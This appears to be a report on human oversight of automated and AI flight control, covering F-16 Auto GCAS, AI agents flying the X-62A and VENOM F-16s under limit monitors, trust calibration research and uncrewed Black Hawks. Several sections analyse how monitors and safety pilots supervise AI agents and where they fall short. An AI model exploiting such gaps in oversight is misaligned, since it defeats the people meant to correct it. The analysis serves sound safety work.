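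Earlier F-16s have analog computers. Their circuits filter, amplify and add voltages without running any program, so Burns said "there was no software to modify". Griffin and colleagues counted about 1,400 such jets in 2012, some 400 of them American. If engineers had altered the circuits, they would have had to repeat much of the safety testing in simulators and in flight. A new digital computer would have cost far more than anyone would spend on an old aircraft.

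The existing analog computer has four redundant branches, so that the aircraft can survive a fault in one. Each branch has five circuit cards and an empty slot. The team put a digital processor card into each empty slot, redesigned the motherboard, linked the new cards so that they could manage failures, and connected the computer to the jet's other electronics. They called the result a hybrid flight control computer.

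The hybrid computer's commands join the stick and pedal signals before the analog circuits receive them. Those circuits can therefore carry out an automatic recovery, or fly-up, the same way they carry out a pilot's commands. The engineers did not have to change the circuit cards that keep the aircraft stable, so they avoided most of the recertification. *Collision Avoidance Technology Expands to F-16 Aircraft* (Woodard, 2013) reports nearly 100 fly-ups with the hybrid computer in a simulator, with results very close to those of the digital jets.

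The digital fleet received the system much sooner. According to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, AFRL's development programme had completed 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure by autumn 2010. Installation began in September 2014, and more than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016.

Norris reports in *USAF Approves Collision Avoidance For ANG F-16s* that the Air Force approved equipping more than 300 of the Air National Guard's older F-16s with the system. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that flight tests on the Guard's Block 30 aircraft were complete and gives 2020 as the expected fielding date.

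Taiwan is still waiting for Auto GCAS on the 139 older F-16s that it upgraded with a new radar and cockpit by 2023. FlightGlobal attributes the omission to the wiring, structural work and hybrid computer that the system requires. *BAE Systems to upgrade Taiwan F-16 flight-control computer avionics* (Keller, 2022) describes a five-year, $92 million contract for the computers. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) cites a defence ministry report that moved completion from 2026 to the end of 2028. The United States released new flight control software for testing in July 2026 and has begun shipping the kits in batches. Focus Taiwan's *F-16 collision avoidance system to go fully operational in 2028* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Lee Ching-jan had also given legislators the 2028 date in May. If Taiwan meets that date, the last of its analog F-16s will receive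 the system 14 years after the first American digital ones did.

### Saves and crashes

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2 December 2026) reports that Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures when announcing that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's page lists the same totals alongside fielding plans for 2019 and 2020, so either saves have become rare or the company has not updated its count for some time.

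The individual cases are still persuasive. In the best-known case, a student with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre while the instructor called for a pull-up. The system rolled the jet upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness and added to the pull. According to Fighter Sweep, the episode lasted just under 30 seconds from loss of control to full recovery. Lockheed Martin has published the video from the head-up display.

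It is harder to establish how many crashes the system prevents overall. Doby predicted that it would eliminate 90 percent of F-16 crashes of this type, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 98 percent. Lyons and colleagues describe the higher figure as a design target based on past accidents. Comparing accident rates per flight hour before and after 2014 would provide better evidence than either figure or a list of saves.

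The clearest failure came in South Korea in May 2023. An F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024). Within half a minute the fault had disabled the inertial navigation system, the horizon lines on the head-up display and Auto GCAS, the system meant to rescue a disoriented pilot. Left with two horizon instruments that disagreed, the pilot became disoriented in cloud and ejected at 710 feet (about 216 metres).

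In December 2023 another F-16 from the same base crashed after its combined GPS and inertial unit failed in cloud and the backup instrument gave false readings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that this pilot also ejected safely. Auto GCAS depends on the kind of position data this unit supplies, so it is a poor safeguard against the unit's failure.

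Captain Hsin Po-yi of Taiwan's air force died in January 2026 when his F-16, which did not have Auto GCAS, crashed. His navigation had failed, and he lost the lead aircraft in cloud and became disoriented. Public pressure for Auto GCAS grew after the crash. Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash* reports that Taiwan's government watchdog found the system would not have directly addressed the navigation failure, but still urged the air force to speed up its installation.

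Other fatal crashes are harder to classify. The Air Force Accident Investigation Board (2021) attributed the December 2020 loss of an F-16 in Michigan to the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation. That accident and the Thunderbirds crash are evidence against Auto GCAS only if the jets had the system and it was working.

### What pilots thought of it

Because pilots can switch the system off, its value depends on whether they trust it. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots cared most that the system did not produce false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and the chevrons, which let them anticipate a fly-up. The manoeuvre was familiar because pilots train to recover the same way, with wings level and a 5 g pull.

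Fifteen test pilots are a small sample, and test pilots know far more about a new system than the pilots in the squadrons that receive it. Researchers therefore later surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online about their attitudes to the technology. Only about 12 percent had experienced an activation, so most of the answers were not based on firsthand experience of the system acting in an emergency.

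*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a field study. The researchers found that pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy scepticism about it. News that it had saved lives increased trust, and pilots tended to attribute faults to the hardware. The researchers had not expected to find that an activation did no damage to a pilot's reputation. This matters because a pilot who feared embarrassment would have a reason to turn the system off.

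Both groups of researchers worried that pilots could also use the chevrons, which show how close the system is to acting, to fly lower or more aggressively. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may come to believe Auto GCAS will always save them and treat it as a combat tool. Its designers had assumed that pilots would fly exactly as they had without it.

### Why the pilot remained in charge

Auto GCAS acts without the pilot's approval, but it has taken away very little of the pilot's oversight, largely because its task is so narrow. It has one response to one danger, and a pilot can learn in a short briefing what it will do. Even a modest extension of the task makes the system's behaviour harder to learn. Burns noted that a heavily loaded C-130 transport might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it, and the system for avoiding mid-air collisions has to choose among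 nine manoeuvres.

The system also takes control rarely, and only for seconds at a time. The pilot flies the rest of the sortie by hand, so the out-of-the-loop problem hardly arises. Mode confusion is unlikely too, because a conscious pilot would almost certainly notice a 5 g pull-up.

No pilot wants to hit the ground, so the designers did not have to decide whose judgement should prevail if the pilot and the system had different goals. They could concentrate on when the system should act. In effect, they built a limit monitor around a human pilot, and the same idea is useful around an AI agent. But few military decisions have an outcome that everyone involved would choose in advance, and a system that acts this late leaves no time to discuss which outcome is right.

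The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and the US Navy is about to begin installing it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

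## AI agents flying the X-62A and the VENOM F-16s

Auto GCAS flies an F-16 for a few seconds in an emergency, but since December 2022 the US Air Force has also let AI agents fly F-16s through entire mock air battles. An AI agent here is software trained by machine learning that chooses control actions, such as how hard to turn. A pilot sits in the cockpit throughout and can take back control. The agents first flew the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind research aircraft, and in July 2026 they started flying standard F-16s modified under a programme called VENOM.

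The best-known flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started in 2019. ACE used dogfights, which are fights between aircraft within sight of each other, to test whether pilots could trust AI with a dangerous task. In August 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how agents came to fly a real jet a little over two years later.

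### A limit monitor older than the AI

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. The school has used it for more than two decades to test new flight control schemes, some of which were bound to work badly, so the aircraft already had a limit monitor. A limit monitor is separate, simpler software or hardware that disconnects or overrides the experimental controls when the vehicle nears a set limit.

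According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, this monitor dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits. In 2022 engineers gave the aircraft more computing power to run machine-learning models but left the monitor unchanged. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot, who is on board for this purpose.

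Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that after a trip a pilot must "almost take a breath for a second". The situation still appears to get worse at first, then slowly improves. The safety pilot must therefore begin by doing nothing, which requires confidence in the monitor.

The F-16's ordinary flight control computer sits beneath the monitor. The F-16 is unstable without constant computer corrections, so the computer interprets a pilot's stick movements as requests. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, explains that the ACE agents commanded the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does. Earlier research suggested that an agent moving the control surfaces directly would probably fail.

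This arrangement lets engineers change the AI quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that in December 2022 engineers swapped one team's agent for another's in minutes. They could also fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. An official credited the safety trips for this. Safety on the X-62A depends on the monitor, the flight control computer and the safety pilot, none of which changes when the agent does. If it depended on the agent, every new version would need a new safety case. Gray said that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

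The monitor keeps the aircraft within a safe operating envelope, but an agent could chase the wrong target without leaving that envelope. Rapid changes to the agents also complicate the safety pilot's job, because a pilot who learned in the morning how an agent tends to open a fight may be supervising a different version in the afternoon, with behavior that nobody has yet seen in flight.

### The flights of 2022 and 2023

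EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for ACE's first flights in December 2022. The agents used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the teams had no major problems but found differences from the simulations, as he had expected. A separate Air Force programme used the same aircraft for simulated combat beyond visual range.

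The ACE team made 21 flights between then and September 2023 and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, and some changes to the flight control software took less than a day. These figures show how fast the engineers could work under the monitor's protection, but they don't measure the software's quality.

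In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour (1,930 km/h). Kohler reports that during these dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI.

This result is good but narrow. It covers only the pilots' switch during the dogfights, not the flights that led up to them or the automatic safety trips. A count of those trips would be more informative because it would show how often the agents approached a limit, but the Air Force does not appear to have published one.

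Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials also withheld the win/loss record on national security grounds. Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. The record would still matter for oversight, because an agent that flies cautiously is easier to supervise than one that flies to win. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much fighting ability, if any, the agents gave up to stay safe.

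The closest thing to a score is a remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who said after a DARPA briefing in late 2023 that the AI won "routinely" in the test as DARPA had structured it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes the remark, but it is unclear whether Kendall meant these flights or simulations. DefenseScoop also quotes the Pentagon as saying the team trained and tested the agents to obey combat training rules, stay within weapons engagement zones and keep a clear avenue of fire.

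The Pentagon said this work was being done before formal methods existed for verifying such software. Col. James Valpiani, then commander of the Test Pilot School, said in April 2024 that an aircraft controlled by machine learning had no route to flight certification. The uncertified agents were able to fly because the arrangement around them was certified.

### What a safety pilot can check in 1.1 seconds

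The Air Force's figure of 1,200 miles per hour could be the speed of one aircraft or the speed at which the two approached each other. The latter is much more likely. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles per hour when it took Kendall through mock combat. Two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed would close at about 1,100. If 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, was the closing speed, then

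2,000 feet ÷ 1,760 feet per second ≈ 1.1 seconds.

At 2,000 feet apart, the closest they came, the aircraft would have collided in 1.1 seconds if they had been pointing straight at each other and neither had turned. They presumably passed each other safely. The 1.1 seconds is therefore a worst case, the time the safety pilot would have to correct the agent if it failed to turn away.

Kendall said that the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to do something. Suppose that a safety pilot notices the danger, decides and acts within half a second. That leaves a little over 0.6 seconds to move the aircraft. A 5 g pull, as hard as the one Auto GCAS uses, would displace it by about

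½ × 5 × 9.81 × 0.64² ≈ 10 metres,

which is roughly the wingspan of an F-16. Even this is optimistic, because the force takes time to build up. Half a second is also the reaction of someone who already knows what to look for. It leaves almost no time for understanding, which took the alert pilot in the earlier autopilot example four seconds.

In 1.1 seconds, a safety pilot can perhaps see that the other jet is growing larger without drifting across the canopy, a sign that the two will collide. The pilot cannot check whether the agent has the opponent's position right, or work out what the agent is about to do. Ten seconds before the aircraft would meet, they are still more than three miles (about five kilometres) apart, and the pilot can compare their paths with the plan and stop the run if they do not match. This works only if everyone has agreed beforehand what the paths should look like.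 The team had time to learn what to expect because it progressed gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes.

In combat, breaking off at three miles could mean losing the fight. Kendall accepted that people could supervise the AI but added that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". He said a pilot takes tenths of a second to react, whereas he thought an AI would need a microsecond. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the AI's advantage, since the aircraft takes the same time to respond to either. But it does show why having a human on the loop is difficult in a dogfight, where the pilot can switch the agent off but seldom has time to judge whether to.

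### Live sensors and gentler limits

According to Search, the agents of 2023 did not have to find the opponent with sensors, because they received data about it directly. No agent would have this advantage in a war. This data could consist of fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors may produce megabits of data every second. Radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and an infrared sensor can lose a target that does not stand out against the sky.

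In April 2026 the Test Pilot School removed part of this advantage by having an agent use live data from an infrared sensor in a pod. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. The safety pilot must now also consider sensor error. If an agent with near-perfect data does something odd, it has probably chosen the wrong manoeuvre, but an agent that relies on a sensor may have chosen a sensible manoeuvre based on the wrong target position.

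A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its operators set. Such rules could in principle cover more than the aircraft's physical condition, such as which areas it must avoid.

Researchers have also tried to enforce the limits less abruptly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails, which the researchers tested on the X-62A in September 2024. Guardrails gradually mixes in a safe command as the aircraft approaches a limit, whereas a safety trip takes all control away from the experimental software at once.

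It needs a simple model of how the aircraft moves, a set of limits and a backup manoeuvre, which in these tests was a level 180-degree turn. The software predicts the path the aircraft would take if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. The smallest safety margin anywhere on that path is h. (The full definition also requires the manoeuvre to end in a safe state.) The command that reaches the aircraft is

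(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup command,

where λ = e^(−βh) as long as h is positive, and λ = 1 once the margin has gone. The constant β determines how early the software begins to intervene. If β were 0.01 per foot, a value chosen here only for illustration, the backup command would make up less than 1 percent of the mixture at a margin of 500 feet, 37 percent at 100 feet and all of it at zero. Like Auto GCAS, the system tests the path of a recovery, but it has no single moment at which it takes over.

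The team completed 14 test points in five flights with a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot commanded far more than the permitted 4 g, and the measured force exceeded the limit by only a fraction of a g. In another, the pilot tried to climb through a 22,700-foot ceiling and then descend through an 18,700-foot floor, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. The results are encouraging, though the system's model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Guardrails is also intended to supervise AI agents, but no agent flew in these tests.

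Smooth blending makes oversight harder. A safety trip is disconcerting, but it makes the transfer of control obvious. Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to feel no abrupt change, so a pilot could fly for some time without realising that part of each command came from the software. This could cause mode confusion unless the cockpit showed how much of the command was the pilot's own, for example by displaying λ.

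### VENOM and the standard F-16

The X-62A is unlike any aircraft in a fighter squadron. Search attributes ACE's success to tens of millions of dollars, years of work with specialised software and hardware, and hundreds of experts. VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model) is an attempt to get similar results from standard F-16s, which pilots call Vipers. The Air Force assigned six of them to the programme at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The first three arrived in April 2024 and the last a year later.

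The throttle was the main physical obstacle. The F-16 already had actuators for its control surfaces, but the pilot set engine thrust by hand. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* reports that engineers are adding an auto-throttle so the software can control thrust too.

The rest of the VENOM Autonomy Kit connects the agent to the flight controls and to the mission systems, including the sensors. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the work for DARPA, said the team did this "without changing the jet's core software" (DARPA, 2026). The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control.

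A single deliberate switch is much better than the unnoticed steering transfer on the *McCain*, but the pilot still needs a display that clearly shows whether the pilot or the AI is flying. DARPA's announcement does not describe such a display.

Engineers tested the agents in simulators before any flight. From 2024 they ran one-on-one and later two-on-two fights, within and beyond visual range. Maj. Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron said they could run a scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions varied. Further tests in an F-16 simulator were to confirm that the agent's commands could not "break the aircraft or pilot". The aircraft had to stay within its flight envelope whatever the agent commanded, and aggressive manoeuvres had to stay within what a human body can withstand.

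The limit that protects the pilot is essential to oversight. An agent is not affected by g-forces, so it could fly a turn that the airframe survives but that leaves the pilot unconscious and unable to supervise it. The Thunderbirds accident showed that even an expert can lose consciousness in a manoeuvre he chose himself, and a pilot has less chance to prepare for one that the software starts unexpectedly.

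In April 2025 the team hoped to have a fully modified jet ready for testing around October 2025, about 18 months after the first jets arrived. The first flights took place in June 2026, after months of ground tests, to check that the modified aircraft worked properly and safely. An AI agent first controlled one of the jets in July (King, 2026, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*), with pilots on board to monitor it.

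The VENOM F-16s will keep their pilots. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) quotes a squadron commander who said in 2024 that a VENOM aircraft would never fly "without a human component". The pilot can start and stop specific algorithms during a flight, an arrangement the Air Force calls human-on-the-loop.

Neither DARPA nor the Air Force appears to have published results from VENOM flights after July. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026, describes AI-flown mock dogfights as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets for this in the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which will involve several aircraft and several agents at once. Valpiani said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI performs and how far people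 can trust it.

Greater distance would give the safety pilot more time, but it would also take away the best independent check on the agent, the pilot's own eyesight. In a dogfight the pilot can see whether the opponent is where the agent is steering. Beyond visual range the pilot depends on sensors, which may be the same ones that feed the agent.

### Why the core software stayed as it was

Rewriting the F-16's core software for AI would have required engineers to repeat much of its safety testing, as with changes to the analog circuits of the older jets. It could also have introduced faults that affect the aircraft even when a person is flying. With a separate kit, the pilot can switch back to controls that behave as they did before.

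Another obstacle is that an armed force may own an aircraft without having the right or the technical information to change its software. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticises the Pentagon for often developing weapons that only one contractor can update or maintain. A new supplier also needs to know how the existing parts exchange data. If these interfaces are closed, the government may have to buy the information from the original manufacturer or pay to redesign the connection.

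The usual remedy is a modular open systems approach. Designers divide a weapon into components and connect the important ones through published standards, so that a different company can replace one without disturbing the rest. GAO compares this to a wall socket, which accepts any appliance with the right plug. Connections need to be open only between parts that are likely to change, fail or need to work with other systems.

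The case for open architectures is strong for AI because agents change much faster than aircraft. The X-62A has an open-architecture computer, and engineers installed an outside supplier's agent in it for HAVE HOLIDAYS. Ryan reports that ground testing for HAVE HOLIDAYS and the infrared intercepts took less than three months. Competition among suppliers might also reduce the cost of operating and maintaining weapons, which GAO puts at about 70 percent of their lifetime cost.

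One sensible objection is that published interfaces may help an adversary find weaknesses to attack. Another is that the extra design work would take time and money, as some programmes told GAO. In a 2023 Pentagon survey, programmes said the approach was expensive to apply to existing systems because they had to modify the design and acquire the rights to the interface data. The approach is therefore hardest to adopt in legacy equipment, where an AI retrofit would need it.

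Adoption of open systems has been slow even in new weapons. The Pentagon first encouraged them 30 years ago, and a law passed in 2016 required major new programmes to use them as far as practicable. GAO reviewed 20 programmes that started after that law. Fourteen reported using open systems at least to some extent, but none had formally analysed the costs and benefits, and most had left out some key planning elements. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's 14 recommendations. In its June 2025 annual assessment of weapon programmes, GAO again found that most reported using open systems, but few combined them with other good practices, such as fielding a basic version first and improving it in steps.

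An open architecture is useful for oversight but not sufficient. It could make it easier to install a better limit monitor or a clearer display from another company, but it also makes it easier to replace an agent before pilots have got to know it. A kit that leaves the core software unchanged also keeps the assumptions its designers made about the pilot. For example, an old safeguard that relies on a warning tone has no effect on an agent that has no input for the tone.

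### Measuring whether pilots trust the agent

DARPA wanted the pilot of an AI-flown fighter to manage the wider battle while the agent flew the dogfight. This is a concern because people in the earlier simulator experiment on automation bias missed more automation failures when they had other tasks to do. ACE therefore included research on whether pilots trusted the agent too much or too little.

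The software company SoarTech led the first phase. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), its researchers combined records of how pilots interacted with the system with physiological data. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, gives definitions, borrowed from an earlier study, that compare three probabilities:

- P(auto) is the chance that the agent succeeds at the task.
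- P(man) is the chance that the pilot succeeds by hand.
- P(trust) is the pilot's own estimate of P(auto).

A pilot trusts the agent too much if P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto), and too little if P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto), where P(trust) is the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance of winning, P(man) is the pilot's own chance, and P(auto) is the agent's actual chance. For example, a pilot who would win 70 percent of fights and believes the agent would win 80 percent would let it fly, which is a mistake if the agent would really win only 60 percent. The definition counts only errors that lead to the wrong choice of who flies. If the same pilot estimates the agent's chance at 95 percent when it is really 80, the estimate is much too high, but leaving the agent in control is still the right choice.

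Taylor's team built a virtual-reality cockpit in which the pilot's helmet display showed whether the agent rated the fight as going well, evenly or badly. The display also estimated the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds and warned of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the rating useful, though some wanted to see it only when the fight was going badly. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate, and the estimate was useful only if it was reliable. The turn warnings were not fully working when the pilots evaluated them.

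The team also found that the agents reassessed the situation constantly, often several times within a second, so the display had to change more slowly for people to follow it. This limits how well people can know what an agent is doing, because a display slow enough to read may show an assessment that the agent has already replaced.

Other researchers studied pilots' trust in autonomy during flight. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory has two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors that record a pilot's physiological responses. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with nine live-flight scenarios, in which nine pilots each monitored an autonomous agent in a dogfight while doing a mission-management task. The researchers looked for signs of trust in how the pilots disengaged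 the agent, how they divided their checks between it and their other work, and their mental workload. They compared these measures with conventional trust ratings.

Highland and colleagues left for later work whether the trust they measured was appropriate, excessive or insufficient. This is the most important question for oversight, and it cannot be answered from pilots' behaviour alone. A pilot who never disengages the agent may be supervising a good agent well or a bad one carelessly. The 2023 dogfights, in which no safety pilot used the switch, are ambiguous too. The agents may have flown well throughout, but in the closest passes a pilot would hardly have had time to use the switch.

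DARPA held a larger trust exercise in simulators in January 2023 and planned follow-on flights in the X-62A for later that year. *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* (Kohler, October 2024) reports that the L-29s also came to Edwards Air Force Base for a month of research, which included a trust project for ACE called Have Fortitude.

The newest results come from *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which ACE partly funded. Pilots performed combat tasks other than flying during live manoeuvres, with and without a system that helped them divide their attention. With the system, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. But the agents' control was only simulated, so the pilots were not supervising an AI that could make its own mistakes in the air. More trust is also not necessarily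 an improvement, since Taylor notes that a good display must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the system less.

All these methods need a reliable estimate of how good the agent is in the current situation. A team that changes its agent within hours will have little record of the new version's performance on which to base that estimate.

### Agents for aircraft with nobody aboard

The test aircraft carry a safety pilot, but the agents, or others developed from them, are meant partly for aircraft without one. DARPA says the AIR tests will prepare the way for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. Kendall has said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to proceed with the drones, and Search gives the planned number as over one thousand.

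On the X-62A, a safety trip gives control to a person on board who has felt every turn and can look outside. A drone has no one on board to take over. It could pass control to a remote operator, but that person would have to understand the situation from a screen, and the data link would add delay and might fail. It could instead carry out a backup manoeuvre by itself, such as the level turn that Guardrails uses. That may be enough to keep the drone from hitting the ground or leaving its assigned area, but during a fight, a predictable level turn could get it shot down.

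Without a pilot, nobody aboard could be injured or lose consciousness, and designers could allow harder turns. But the flights so far provide little evidence of how safe the agents would be alone, because the results also depended on the judgement of test pilots who knew the plan for each run, could stop it early and had only one aircraft to watch.

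## The Black Hawk helicopter converted to fly without a crew

A converted UH-60 Black Hawk, the US Army's standard transport helicopter, has flown with nobody aboard, whereas the AI-flown F-16s keep a pilot in the aircraft. A Black Hawk normally has two pilots and a crew chief, who looks after the cabin and the load. The conversion began as a way to give pilots an automated assistant, and by 2025 a soldier who was not a pilot was directing the helicopter from a tablet.

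### From an assistant to an empty helicopter

DARPA launched the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) in 2014. Upgrading the electronics and software of an existing aircraft could cost tens of millions of dollars, so DARPA (2014) wanted a removable kit that would suit many types of aircraft and let them fly with fewer crew.

By the end of 2016, DARPA had demonstrated ALIAS in three small aeroplanes and a Sikorsky S-76 helicopter, which pilots flew by swiping and tapping a tablet. DARPA chose Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that makes the Black Hawk, for the next phase. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sikorsky Awarded Contract for Removable Aircraft Automation System* puts the contract at $35.7 million, including $14.4 million from Sikorsky. Sikorsky installed its autonomy software, MATRIX, in an old UH-60A that it calls the Optionally Piloted Vehicle (OPV), and began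 flight tests in 2019.

On 5 February 2022, a pilot at Fort Campbell in Kentucky turned a switch in the Black Hawk's cockpit from two pilots to zero and walked away. The helicopter then completed its pre-flight checklist, started its engines and took off, according to Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022). DARPA says the flight lasted 30 minutes. TWZ's *A UH-60 Black Hawk Helicopter Just Flew Without Anyone Onboard* quotes a company statement that the obstacles it steered around existed only in an onboard simulation. The flight therefore tested how the software steered around obstacles, but not whether its sensors could find them.

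More demanding flights followed that October at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The figures come from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* (2022), which reports three flights totalling 2.4 hours. With nobody aboard, the helicopter carried 500 pounds (226 kg) of real and simulated blood for 50 minutes at 100 knots, at times only 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground. It also carried a 2,600-pound (1,179 kg) load on a 40-foot sling. A Sikorsky director said MATRIX was ready to pass to the Army. DARPA was more cautious, saying the flights showed how piloted helicopters "could one day" fly complex missions with a smaller crew or none.

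The Army received its own converted helicopter, the experimental UH-60MX, in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Army receives first optionally piloted Black Hawk helicopter* (2026) reports that DARPA had paid Sikorsky $6 million to add MATRIX and begin testing. The U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) calls the technology reliable and ready for formal evaluation, but the Army made that judgement before the evaluation began. The Army planned to test how well people could control the helicopter from the ground and how it performed by itself in realistic missions. It does not appear to have published results by early December. It also wants to use the helicopter to develop a kit for hundreds of other Black Hawks.

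Sikorsky has also built a version that can never carry pilots. It made the U-Hawk from a retired UH-60L by removing the cockpit and the crew chief's station and fitting clamshell doors in the nose. Lockheed Martin (2025) says the work took 10 months and increased cargo space by 25 percent. The Army has apparently not asked for such an aircraft (Shephard Media, *AUSA 2025*, 2025). In mid-October 2026, Valduga still expected the first flight before the end of the year (*Sikorsky quer manter o Black Hawk em operação até 2070*, 2026), and no report of one seems to have appeared since.

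The Army is also paying for a rival conversion of the UH-60L, the RUC-60, by Near Earth Autonomy, Honeywell and other companies. It is meant to carry up to 8,000 pounds (3,600 kg) of cargo without a crew. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the RUC-60 took off, followed the terrain at 300 feet and landed by itself in Tennessee on 19 November 2026. More demonstrations are due in 2027.

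### Replacing the mechanical controls

The F-16 already had electronic flight controls when engineers added an AI agent. In an ordinary Black Hawk, rods and cranks connect the pilot's stick, lever and pedals to the rotors, with hydraulic assistance. The helicopter's stabilisation system makes corrections, but its designers did not intend it to fly a whole mission.

Aurora Flight Sciences, one of Sikorsky's competitors in ALIAS, tried to leave the existing controls unchanged. Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* describes how Aurora's robot landed a simulated Boeing 737 by working the controls much as a pilot would. Such a robot doesn't need an electronic connection to every part of the aircraft, and a mechanic could remove it so a pilot could use the seat again.

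Sikorsky replaced the mechanical controls with an electronic, or fly-by-wire, system like the F-16's. In the helicopter, actuators set the angle of the rotor blades. The OPV's system has "full authority", which means the computer can move the controls through their entire range. A command from MATRIX can therefore reach the rotors in the same way as a command from the stick.

Replacing the control rods with fly-by-wire makes the original aim of a removable kit hard to meet. An engineer could take out the autonomy computer, but nobody would reinstall the rods between missions. The change also affects what a pilot can do about a fault. Pilots who are strong enough can physically overpower an autopilot that moves mechanical controls. With fly-by-wire, they can overrule MATRIX only through flight control computers that also carry its commands, so those computers have to be extremely reliable.

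The Army's kit also lets other companies add software. In April 2025, the company Rain used the OPV to demonstrate firefighting in California. Rain's software found a fire with an infrared camera, planned an approach and commanded the helicopter to fly it and release the water. Anyone overseeing such a flight must know the limits of both Rain's software, which chooses the target, and the other company's software, which flies the helicopter there.

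### From "deliver here" to a flight

Instead of moving a stick, the operator gives MATRIX a goal. A delivery proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The operator enters a destination and a task on the tablet.
2. The flight computer compiles a flight plan from the destination, the distance and the terrain.
3. On the operator's command, the helicopter completes its checks, starts up and takes off.
4. On the way, the software compares obstacle data with the planned path and steers around anything in it.
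5. At the destination, the helicopter lands or holds a hover at the height the operator has set.
6. The same operator, or another one at the site, orders the release of the load, a new flight or a shutdown.

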